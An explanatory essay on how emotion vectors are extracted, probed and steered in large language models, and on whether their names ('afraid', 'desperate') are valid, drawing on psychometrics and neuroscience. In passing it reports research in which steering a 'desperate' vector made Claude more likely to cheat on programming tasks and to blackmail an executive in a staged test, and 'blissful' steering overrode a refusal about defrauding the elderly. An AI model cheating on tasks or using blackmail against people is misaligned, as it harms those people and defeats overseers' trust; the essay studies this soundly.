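# Validating Emotion Names for Patterns Inside Neural Networks

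## How emotion vectors are extracted, read and steered

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them many times, and turns the result back into text. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that go along with concepts people recognise, and they have named some of the patterns after emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published in April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) described 171 such patterns, including "afraid", "calm" and "desperate", in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Artificially strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks and, in a staged test, to attempt blackmail. A developer who wants to monitor a model for "desperation" therefore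 needs to know what the "desperate" pattern measures.

Emotion vectors are directions in a model's internal activity, computed from texts chosen to depict a named emotion. Validating a vector's name means testing whether it encodes that emotion or something that usually accompanies it in writing. This is a narrower question than whether the model feels anything, which Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, leaves open.

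### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token in a fixed table (the embedding) to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model on which outside researchers have repeated Anthropic's work, each vector holds 4,608 numbers and there are 46 layers. Anthropic has not disclosed how many layers Claude Sonnet 4.5 has.

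Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the update for a vector *x* in essentially this form:

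$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a second table, the unembedding, converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores set the probabilities for the next token.

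This additive design is why researchers look for directions rather than single "fear numbers". Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no individual coordinate has a privileged meaning. The design also makes it natural to add a vector by hand, since the layers already add vectors. The idea that an emotion occupies a single direction is still an assumption, and one vector may represent blended or complex emotions poorly.

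### From 205,200 stories to 171 vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless", and 100 everyday premises, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice or two coworkers getting stuck in an elevator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote twelve stories of about a paragraph for each pairing of word and premise, which gave 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The researchers named the emotion in the prompt but told the model not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. In one "calm" story, a man learns that a flood at the office has cancelled his surprise party. He breathes evenly, decides that this works out fine, and opens his next report. The researchers checked ten stories by hand for each of thirty emotions.

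They then fed the stories back through the same model and recorded the residual stream at each layer. They skipped the first 49 tokens of each story, because the emotion may take a few lines to become apparent, and averaged over the rest to get one vector per layer. They averaged these vectors over all the stories for an emotion *e* to get a mean vector, $\mu_e$.

Most of what is in that mean has nothing to do with the emotion. It also reflects the fact that the text is English, that it is fiction, and that it concerns neighbors and inheritances. All 171 means share this material, so the researchers subtracted the average of the 171:

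$$u_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171} \mu_j$$

Every emotion had the same 100 premises, so the subtraction also cancels the average contribution of topic. The result compares "afraid" stories with the average emotional story rather than with neutral text, so each vector depends partly on the other 170 words on the list.

The vectors still sometimes moved with things unrelated to emotion, so the team added a clean-up step. They had a model write deliberately flat dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, about code or facts or practical tasks, with no pleasantries. On the model's activity over these dialogues they ran principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept the leading components, $p_1$ to $p_K$, that together explain 50% of the variance, and removed from each emotion vector whatever lay along them:

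$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_e \cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

Each $p_k$ has length one, so the dot product $u_e \cdot p_k$ (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) measures how far $u_e$ extends along $p_k$. The emotion vector is $v_e$.

It is not entirely clear what the clean-up removes. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, ran the same procedure on Gemma 2 27B, and the clean-up removed 18% of the raw vectors' variance. Hollowell's follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), suggests that the removed components mostly carry word frequency, length and formatting, but does not measure this. The uncertainty does not matter much for Claude, since Anthropic's qualitative findings also held for the uncleaned vectors.

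Most of the published results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Early layers reflect the emotional connotations of individual words. In Anthropic's tests, activity at the later layer reflects context and relates to the text the model is about to produce.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's vectors had only two numbers instead of thousands, and the word list had three emotions. The figures below are invented. The average of the three emotions' means is (6, 5), and a single neutral component points along (0.6, 0.8), which has length one.

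| Stories | Mean activity | After subtracting (6, 5) | After removing the neutral direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| afraid | (11, 5) | (5, 0) | (3.2, −2.4) |
| calm | (2, 8) | (−4, 3) | (−4, 3) |
| angry | (5, 2) | (−1, −3) | (0.8, −0.6) |

For "afraid", the dot product with the neutral direction is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) from (5, 0) leaves (3.2, −2.4). The "calm" vector has a dot product of zero, so it doesn't change. "Angry" shrinks to about a third of its length, because most of what distinguished the angry stories lay along a direction in which activations also vary a lot during unemotional dialogue about code.

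Removing one of the two dimensions leaves every vector on a single line, and "afraid" and "angry" now point the same way. A real model has thousands of dimensions, yet its vectors for near-synonyms still point in almost the same direction. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found a cosine similarity of 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared".

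### Other recipes

Some papers extract emotion vectors differently. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, also bans emotion words, starts at the 50th token and subtracts the mean. But it uses 23 emotions, with 125 stories each, on a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One method in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the model's activity on neutral text instead of the average over emotions. It measures activity in the middle layer at the midpoint of each story, using ten stories per emotion.

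Choices made during extraction can change the resulting vectors. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from two open models using nine stories per emotion, and varied which of the two models had written the stories. In both models, how clearly the vectors separated intense emotions from quiet ones depended heavily on which model had written the stories. An "afraid" vector therefore depends on the model, the word list, the stories and the extraction method, so two papers that both report one may not be describing the same thing.

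### Reading a vector as a probe

A probe is a simple, often linear, readout of how strongly a pattern is present in a model's activity. Many probes are small classifiers trained on labelled examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the popularity of probes to a wave of studies testing whether sentence length or syntactic categories could be recovered from a layer, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. An emotion vector can serve as a probe without further training. Its score at a token is the dot product of the vector and the residual stream at that token. In the invented example, the "afraid" vector scaled to length one is (0.8, −0.6). A token whose activity is (9, 2) scores 7.2 − 1.2 = 6, and a token at (4, 7) scores 3.2 − 4.2 = −1. Repeating this along a document shows where the score rises and falls.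 Sofroniew and colleagues often take the reading at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply begins. They also ran the probes over a large collection of ordinary documents, and the highest-scoring passages illustrated the matching emotions.

### Steering

Unlike probing, which only reads a model's activity, steering adds a vector to that activity while the model runs, to see how the output changes. Anthropic states the strength as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream at the layer being steered. If that average were 10 in the toy example, steering toward "afraid" at strength 0.5 would add five units along (0.8, −0.6), which is (4, −3). The token at (4, 7) would move to (8, 4), its "afraid" score would rise from −1 to 4, and all later layers would compute on the altered vector. A negative strength moves the activity in the opposite direction.

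Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model how an unspecified man feels, started the answer with "He feels", and steered at strength 0.5 with each of twelve emotion vectors. Each vector reliably raised the probability of its own emotion word and lowered the probabilities of the other emotion words. Without steering, the model described the man as frustrated and defeated. With the "calm" vector, it described him as calm and content, leaning back with his hands behind his head. This is evidence that later layers respond to the direction, which reading alone could not establish.

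The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength. When asked to describe what it is like to help defraud elderly people, the unsteered model refused. With the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3, it described the activity as delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, its answer was generally cheerful and no longer mentioned the fraud. The researchers note that strong steering may just confuse the model, so a change in behaviour at high strength is weak evidence about what a vector encodes.

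### Features found without labels

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, start from the other end. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activity from a large stock of learned directions, using only a few of them at a time:

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, $f_i$ is how active it is on a given token, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and it uses no emotion words or sorted stories. Features are labelled afterwards. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the standard practice, in which an automatic procedure summarises the inputs that activate each feature. Some studies of emotion in Gemma models use SAE features in place of averaged stories. The features are then learned without emotion words,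 but those words can still influence how researchers choose and name them. A researcher might search thousands of features for one that fits "fear", and a summary of the most activating inputs can mistake something that often accompanies fear for fear itself.

### Valence, arousal and the circumplex

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and their arousal, which is how activated or intense they are. Outrage is unpleasant and high in arousal, while serenity is pleasant and low in arousal. In 1980 the psychologist James Russell arranged emotions around a circle defined by these two dimensions, called the circumplex. The idea has roots in Charles Osgood's 1950s work on how people judge the meaning of words. The main axes of variation among Anthropic's 171 vectors roughly follow valence and arousal, which is one reason the emotion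 names look plausible.

### The word came before the pattern

To extract an emotion vector, a researcher picks a word such as "afraid", puts it into a prompt, averages the model's activity over the resulting stories, and names the average "afraid". This procedure always returns a vector, because any rule for sorting stories into groups would yield a difference between the groups. Sofroniew and colleagues say that a similar method could extract many concepts besides emotions. The existence of an "afraid" vector is therefore no evidence about fear. A high score on the stories used to make the vector is no evidence either, because, as Hollowell remarks, one should expect it.

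A high score on new frightening text is better evidence, but it would also result if the stories consistently shared something other than the emotion. The ban on emotion words may encourage this by pushing the writer toward stock gestures. Anthropic printed five sample stories for each of twelve emotions, and characters wipe their hands on their jeans in the samples for "desperate", "nervous" and "guilty". Subtracting the average over 171 emotions removes what all the stories share, but not what only the tense ones share.

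The name can also be inaccurate in a less obvious way. In one transcript, a user asks for a review of an attached contract, but there is no attachment. The "surprised" score jumps when the missing file comes up in the model's reasoning. The jump fits the label, but it fits equally well with a pattern for violated assumptions, a possibility that Sofroniew and colleagues raise. A text can contain a violated assumption without anyone in it being surprised.

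Such observations establish label-congruent activation, meaning that activity rises on material matching the label. They do not yet show that the label names what the activity represents. An "afraid" vector whose activity rises on frightening passages might encode fear, but it might also encode danger, the bodily signs of stress, or the vocabulary that goes with either. Separating these possibilities requires texts in which one appears without the others. The extraction stories are poorly suited to this because the threat, the tight chest and the fear usually appear together in them.

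## Stating the claim and its rivals before testing

In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about how researchers named the parts of their programs. A programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott called such labels wishful mnemonics. He suggested renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

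If the "afraid" vector is renamed "direction 17", it still scores high on frightening passages, and adding it to the model's activity still makes the word "afraid" more likely. Whether these facts justify the name "afraid" depends on what a researcher is using the name to claim.

### Five claims a name can make

In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' prompts, someone is trying to break into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. Prompts like this raise the "afraid" score just before the model replies. A researcher who calls the pattern "fear" could mean any of five things.

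The least it could mean is label-congruent activation. The break-in prompt is an example, and nobody disputes it.

Calling the pattern an emotion concept representation is a bigger claim, because the pattern then has to encode what fear is. It should appear whether the frightened person is the user, a character in a novel or the assistant, and whether the cause is a burglar or a job interview. This is a claim about knowledge, which doesn't require feeling the emotion, just as a psychiatrist can have a detailed concept of panic without panicking.

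To count as a functional emotion, the concept must also drive the model to speak and act somewhat as a person with that emotion would. Anthropic compares this to the way an actor's beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The main evidence comes from steering. In one scenario, the model blackmailed an executive in 22% of unsteered runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. These results can't support the name "desperate" by themselves, because a vector that actually encodes urgency could also produce them.

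Attributing an emotional state to the system means claiming that the model itself, and not just a character in its text, is in a certain condition. That condition would normally outlast its trigger and change how the model handles what comes next. If the emotion were also felt, there would be something it is like for the model to be afraid.

Sofroniew and colleagues claim only that Claude has emotion concept representations and functional emotions. They found no evidence of an emotional state held in persistent activity, although they note that the model could reconstruct one when needed by attending to earlier tokens. They do not address whether models can have subjective experience, and they say the difference between representing emotions and having them may not matter for understanding behaviour.

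A system need not acquire these things in order. According to *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, a review of animal and human research, emotion states are the only kind of emotion that scientists can validly study in animals, which probably lack emotion concepts. A language model could instead have rich emotion concepts, learned from human writing, but no emotion states. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the others. Zare (2026) similarly argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that neither an intervention that changes behaviour nor an orderly map of how emotions relate to one another establishes that a system feels anything.

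### What else the pattern could be

In practice, most of the uncertainty is in inferring an emotion concept representation from label-congruent activation. The table lists five things other than fear that could produce a high "afraid" score on frightening text.

| Rival explanation | What the "afraid" vector would encode | Tests that separate it from fear |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion vocabulary | Words that often appear near "afraid", such as "panic" or "trembling" | Compare the vector with a simple word-based baseline; use texts with no emotion words; compare across languages |
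| Topic | Subjects that recur in frightening text, such as burglary or illness | Write several emotions into the same topic, and the same emotion into new topics |
| Valence or intensity alone | Anything unpleasant, or anything agitated | Check whether the vector separates fear from anger, which is also unpleasant and intense; compare with psychological models under a plan fixed in advance |
| Quirks of machine-written stories | Stock gestures and phrasing that a model falls back on when asked for a frightened character | Use text by human authors; look for the same categories in features learned without labels |
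| The provoking situation | Danger, whether or not anyone is afraid | Use texts in which someone is calm in danger or frightened in safety; steer with a matched vector for the situation |

Anthropic's experiments already count against some of these rival explanations. In one prompt, a user reports taking some Tylenol, feeling great and wanting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" score rose in the later layers. Only one digit had changed, so neither vocabulary nor topic explains the rise well. But the user in this prompt is not terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the score on the user's words as the model's assessment of the situation. A vector for danger would behave in the same way, so the result doesn't rule out that the vector represents the situation rather than an emotion. The "desperate" vector is similarly ambiguous,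 because one of the words it most directly promotes is "bankrupt", which describes a person's finances and not their feelings.

The blackmail experiments give some evidence against the rival explanation that the vectors track only valence and intensity. Adding the "happy" vector lowered the blackmail rate, and so did adding the "sad" vector, which would be odd if only pleasantness mattered. Subtracting "nervous" raised the rate, while subtracting "desperate" lowered it. Nervousness and desperation are both unpleasant and agitated, so a single signal for unpleasant agitation could not easily produce both results.

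It is harder to rule out that the vectors encode habits of machine-written stories rather than emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors were generally most active on the parts of a story that express or imply the emotion, and they take this as a sign that the vectors mainly encode the emotion. But a model would also put its stock gestures for fear in the parts that express fear, so a vector could be responding to those gestures. The researchers accept that some confounds from the stories probably remain.

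The hardest rival explanation to rule out is that the pattern represents the situation that provokes the emotion. Part of what people know about fear is that danger causes it, so a good representation of fear should respond to danger to some extent. Under the situational-context hypothesis, emotion vectors capture only part of how the model represents situations.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with questionnaires, since nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly and compare it with a test score. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the standard account of how to deal with this. A construct, in their sense, is an attribute that researchers postulate to explain test scores, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures that attribute.

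Their main example is an imaginary test, X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.) The scores can be used to predict sweating without interpreting what X measures. Someone might conclude that X measures proneness to anxiety, but it may instead measure academic aspiration, with ambitious students sweating when they fail.

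More data can separate the two explanations. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking. Aspiration would not obviously explain either correlation. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values, which helps rule out aspiration, because a measure of aspiration probably would correlate with them.

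Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A small one for fear might include the claims that threats increase it, that reassurance reduces it, and that it makes people avoid things, whereas anger makes them confront things. Calling a vector "afraid" is justified to the extent that the vector behaves as these claims predict, especially on material unlike the stories that produced it.

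A prediction can fail because the vector doesn't measure fear, because the theory of fear is wrong, or because the experiment is a poor test of either. For example, an "afraid" vector might fail to respond to a frightening story with no emotion words because the story is badly written. Researchers can always find such an excuse afterwards, so Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data for any revised interpretation. Preregistration, which means fixing the measures, predictions and pass marks before the data exist, makes it easier to see when a researcher has revised an interpretation.

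Validity is also a matter of degree. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. The same calculation applies to vectors. If an "afraid" vector's scores correlated 0.60 with a count of fear-related words, across passages where fear is unrelated to wording, then wording would account for 36% of the variation in the scores. The vector might still be useful, but its users would need to know this.

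For the same reason, Cronbach and Meehl ask test developers to state which interpretation they propose, how well they think the evidence supports it, and which alternatives they have considered and rejected. A paper on emotion vectors could meet this standard by reporting results for each rival in the table, including any it could not rule out.

### Fear and anger in one matrix

Four years later, Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) turned part of this reasoning into a procedure. A measure has convergent validity if it correlates strongly with independent measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it correlates only weakly with measures of different things. To check both, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table.

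Researchers use several methods because every score reflects both the trait and the way it was measured. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. Ratings for courtesy correlated 0.74 with ratings for honesty, but only 0.13 with word-association scores for courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected, in large part, a general impression of the child.

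The figures in the next table are invented. Suppose researchers take several hundred new passages about a single character, score each one with an "afraid" vector and an "angry" vector, and ask readers to rate how frightened and how angry the character is.

| | Vector: fear | Vector: anger | Readers: fear | Readers: anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vector: fear** | (0.95) | | | |
| **Vector: anger** | 0.70 | (0.94) | | |
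| **Readers: fear** | **0.55** | 0.45 | (0.85) | |
| **Readers: anger** | 0.42 | **0.50** | 0.20 | (0.88) |

The values in parentheses are reliabilities, or how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself. For a vector, this could be the agreement between two versions extracted from different halves of the stories. The bold values compare the same emotion across the two methods.

A paper that reported only the 0.55 for fear would look like a success, because the vector and the readers clearly agree to some extent. Campbell and Fiske would also compare 0.55 with the correlations that share neither an emotion nor a method, 0.45 and 0.42. It is higher, though not by much. They would then compare it with 0.70, the correlation between the two vectors. By this standard the "afraid" vector does badly, since it has more in common with the "angry" vector than with readers' judgments of fear.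 The readers' own ratings of fear and anger correlate only 0.20, so the passages themselves don't explain the overlap. It probably comes from something that the vectors share, such as a response to any tense scene. (Campbell and Fiske also look for the same pattern of relationships among traits under every method, but that takes at least three traits.)

The matrix is informative only if the methods differ substantially. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity at two ends of a scale, where agreement between very similar methods shows reliability and agreement between very different ones shows validity. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted a second set of vectors from dialogues instead of stories and found that the two sets gave similar readings, with an average r² of 0.66 across emotions. This suggests that the readings don't depend heavily on the text format. But a model also wrote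 the dialogues, from prompts that specified each speaker's emotion, so the result is closer to the reliability end. Ratings by human readers or texts by human authors would be a more independent check.

Zare applies four conditions to emotion vectors that the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2025 for measuring a language model's beliefs. The readings should be accurate. They should be coherent, which includes staying the same when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. The same readout should work across subject areas, and the model should use the representation in producing its output. Zare finds the best evidence for use, partial evidence for coherence, and not enough evidence that one readout works across subjects. In Zare's view, accuracy has no direct equivalent for emotions, because an emotion is not correct or incorrect about the world in the way a belief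 is. That seems right for an emotion someone has, but less so for a representation of a character's emotion. A high "afraid" score for a character whom every reader takes to be calm is evidence of an error, and researchers can count such errors.

### How brain science handled the word "fear"

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about rats. In a standard experiment, a rat hears a tone followed by a mild electric shock. Later, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and changes its heart rate. Researchers called this procedure fear conditioning, and they gave the name "fear system" to the brain circuits through the amygdala that produce these responses.

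*Coming to terms with fear* (LeDoux, 2014) calls the term "fear system" a mistake that LeDoux had helped to spread. In humans, threatening images shown too briefly to notice still activate the amygdala and produce bodily responses, without any reported feeling. Damage to the amygdala prevents threat conditioning but leaves people able to remember the procedure, while damage to the hippocampus prevents them from remembering the procedure but leaves the conditioning intact. Detecting a threat and feeling afraid are therefore different processes, even if the first often contributes to the second.

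The name "fear" affected how people interpreted findings about the amygdala. When a study found that a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain could still feel fear, leading journals ran dramatic headlines. LeDoux points out that the finding was surprising only to people who believed the amygdala produced the feeling. He proposed keeping "fear" for the conscious feeling and using "threat conditioning" and "defensive survival circuits" for the rest.

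Applied strictly to language models, this rule would forbid the name "fear" until someone showed that a model feels afraid, which no current experiment can do. It would also rule out talk of a fear concept, even though one can have that concept without being afraid. Still, "threat" is a safer name than "fear" when researchers know only that a vector responds to dangerous situations.

Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson kept the word "emotion" but defined it by function. According to *Animal emotion*, they define an emotion as an internal state of the central nervous system that causes physiological, behavioural and cognitive responses, and possibly subjective ones. They also proposed features for recognising such states. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* lists four: valence, intensity, persistence (the state tends to outlast its trigger) and generalisation (different triggers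 can produce the same state, and it can occur in different contexts).

Anthropic's vectors do reasonably well on valence and intensity, and they respond to a wide range of contexts, but their persistence is more doubtful. However, these are criteria for emotional states, and a concept does not have to meet them. For example, a reader may think about grief only while reading about it. *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance* describes how Adolphs likewise separates functional emotion states from feelings, concepts of emotions, and the ability to attribute emotions to others. A vector could therefore fail on persistence and still represent the concept of fear very well.

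The answer also depends on how emotion is defined. *Animal emotion* notes that different definitions lead to different conclusions about which animals have emotions. Many animal researchers hedge their terms for this reason. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* gives examples such as "fear-like", Kent Berridge's quotation marks around "liking", and Jaak Panksepp's capitals in RAGE. Anthropic's term "functional emotions" is a similar hedge. It leaves open whether the model feels anything, but it does not make "desperate" a more accurate description of what a vector encodes.

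### Do emotions have signatures at all?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett questions whether categories such as fear have a consistent signature in the brain. *Using the theory of constructed emotion* (Dreisbach, 2022) explains that in Barrett's theory, an emotion is a category with highly diverse members. Fear of a snake and fear of an exam may have little in common physically. Dreisbach also quotes Kurt Danziger's remark that psychologists set out to study events their culture had already taught them to group together as emotions, rather than inventing the concept to explain their findings. Anthropic's list of 171 English words also starts from categories that the culture already had.

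Imaging research gives this view some support. *Brain networks subserving functional core processes of emotions identified with componential modeling* cites several meta-analyses that found no simple one-to-one match between particular emotions and individual brain regions.

In reply, Adolphs (2013), in *The Biology of Fear*, points to rodent studies that found highly specific circuits for fear, although LeDoux would call them threat circuits. Other researchers stopped looking for single regions and trained classifiers on activity across the whole brain. Saarimäki and colleagues reported in 2016 that such a classifier could distinguish six emotions. Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett answered in 2017 that the pattern a classifier learns is a statistical summary that need not appear in any individual case of the emotion.

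This last objection also applies to emotion vectors. Averaging a model's activity over 1,200 "afraid" stories gives a single direction no matter how much the stories differ, so an "afraid" vector doesn't show that the model represents every kind of fear in the same way. To find out, researchers would have to check how closely the activity on individual stories matches the average, and whether stories about fear of a burglar and stories about fear of humiliation form separate groups.

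### What emotion scientists made of the 2026 results

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) use Barrett's argument directly against Anthropic. They note that the same human emotion produces different brain activity in different people and contexts, so a consistent "fear" vector looks to them like a learned semantic representation rather than an emotional process. They conclude that Claude has learned to represent emotional concepts, but that this does not amount to functional emotion.

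Goldenberg and Gross largely agree with Sofroniew and colleagues on the first half of that conclusion, that the vectors represent concepts, but they disagree about the word "functional". They hold that an emotion has to reorganise how a creature processes information. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes are part of the fear itself. They see nothing like this in Claude, whose emotion representations affect the output as any other feature of the context would. They also argue that each pass through the network has a fixed computational structure.

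A transformer always performs the same sequence of operations, but how much it draws on each earlier token depends on the contents of the residual stream, which weakens the argument from fixed structure. Adding an "afraid" vector could in principle make a model concentrate on threatening parts of a text. Anthropic's main experiments measured what the model wrote and chose, so they don't show whether this happens. Goldenberg and Gross say they would change their minds if they saw sustained changes in attention, processing speed and responses across several systems. They do not require a body or conscious feelings, and they already accept that a group of people can have a collective emotion.

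Nicole Rust, in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, is more comfortable with a functional definition. People talk about a laptop's memory without assuming it remembers the way they do. But Rust thinks a word other than "emotion" would probably prevent confusion, and admits that good alternatives are hard to find.

Cronbach and Meehl described a similar dispute, in which one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility. The second can conclude that a test measures aggressiveness while the first concludes from the same evidence that it does not. Anthropic and its critics could likewise agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether Claude has functional emotions. The narrower claim about concepts is easier to settle, because researchers can find out whether a vector tracks fear rather than danger without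 first agreeing on what emotions are for.

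## Checking how the label was attached and what vocabulary alone explains

Papers on emotion vectors usually justify a vector's name with some mix of four reasons: the vector came from stories generated with the emotion word, it promotes related words in the model's output, its highest-scoring passages fit the emotion, and another language model describes it in the same terms. These checks are easy to run, and a vector that fails them badly deserves suspicion. But a vector can pass them by tracking vocabulary alone. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, compares the problem to a depression screener that detects depression only in patients who say they are depressed. The results therefore mean little until someone has measured how much of them vocabulary alone explains.

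### The word in the prompt

The emotion word in the prompt shows which emotion the researchers requested, and a reader can check whether the story depicts it. Anthropic did not release its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of 205,200, and Hollowell read 300 of them. Hollowell judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none used its own emotion word. One of the two failures was a "perplexed" story that was about guilt instead. Nobody else coded the sample, so agreement between readers was not measured, but the labels seem accurate for the stories.

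They could still be wrong for the vectors. "Afraid" stories may share other things besides fear, such as pounding hearts.

### The words a vector promotes

To see which words a vector promotes, researchers multiply it by the unembedding, the table used to score every token. This shortcut, known as the logit lens, skips all the later layers. For Claude's "guilty" vector, Sofroniew and colleagues got a convincing list: "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed".

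Hollowell tried the same thing on six Gemma 2 models. Each of the three sizes, roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, has a base version trained only to predict text and a version tuned to follow instructions. Hollowell tested twelve emotions and counted one as on-theme if at least two of its top five tokens related to the emotion. A fresh session of Claude graded the results using a rubric Hollowell had fixed beforehand. "Guilty" was on-theme in two of the six models and "calm" in only one.

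| Gemma 2 model | Top five tokens for "guilty" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2B base | himself, nightmares, him, blames, blamed | On-theme |
| 2B tuned | himself, him, nightmares, blamed, damals | Off-theme |
| 9B base | tagHelperRunner, deswegen, kvůli, desmotivaciones, deshalb | Off-theme |
| 27B base | guilt, carteles, irée, 졍, etl | Off-theme |
| 27B tuned | guilt, irée, hamed, o°, responsabilità | On-theme |

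These verdicts are fragile. The two 2B models share four of their five tokens but got opposite grades, because one list has "blames" where the other has a German word for "back then". The 27B base model failed even though its top token is "guilt", while the tuned one passed with help from "hamed", presumably a piece of "ashamed". "Calm" failed because its top tokens were only generally pleasant, and the rubric gave no credit for matching valence alone. In the 27B base model, those tokens included "curious", "satisfied" and "enjoy", which would suit a vector for contentment at least as well.

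The other emotions did better, and 56 of the 72 combinations of emotion and model passed. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) used a stricter test. It repeated Anthropic's procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and checked whether each vector had its own emotion word among its top 20 tokens. Only 57 of 171 did, which still counted as a success because Hong had set the pass mark at 20. Some of the other 114 vectors may well promote synonyms, which the test doesn't count.

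A poor list is weak evidence against a name, partly because the result depends on technical choices. When Hollowell applied Gemma's final normalisation step (a rescaling just before the unembedding) to the "guilty" vector, "guilt" dropped out of the top five. The result also depends on the layer. In both 27B models, Hollowell found that the typical emotion word ranked no better than chance among 256,000 tokens at the first layer, and entered the top 10,000 only at layer 23, halfway through the network. In the smaller models, it was in the top 10,000 from the first layer. Someone who read the 27B vectors at layer 10 would have concluded that they had nothing to do with emotion.

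A good word list is also weak evidence for a name, because we would expect a vector that encoded only the vocabulary of guilt to point toward the same words.

### The passages that score highest

Top-scoring passages have the advantage of coming from ordinary documents rather than from the extraction stories, but the tokens where the vectors peak are often uninformative. Hollowell ran the 171 vectors for Gemma 2 27B base over 47,274 documents, about 25 million tokens, and recorded the token at which each vector scored highest. For 90 of the vectors (52.6%), that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". The true share of uninformative peaks is probably higher, because Hollowell did not sort the remaining words, and a word such as "pounding" could refer to a heart or a hammer.

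Numbers were the largest group, and they came from a dataset that replaces people's names with codes. A sentence might begin "NAME_1 was overjoyed", with the score peaking on the "1". The sentence fits the label, but the peak doesn't show where in the sentence the model represents joy, or whether it represents joy rather than, say, a person being described.

Some of this would happen with any vector. When Hollowell ran 200 random directions through the same procedure, 66.0% of their peaks fell on such tokens, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors in that comparison. The emotion vectors did better than random directions, but by less than a page of well-chosen examples would suggest.

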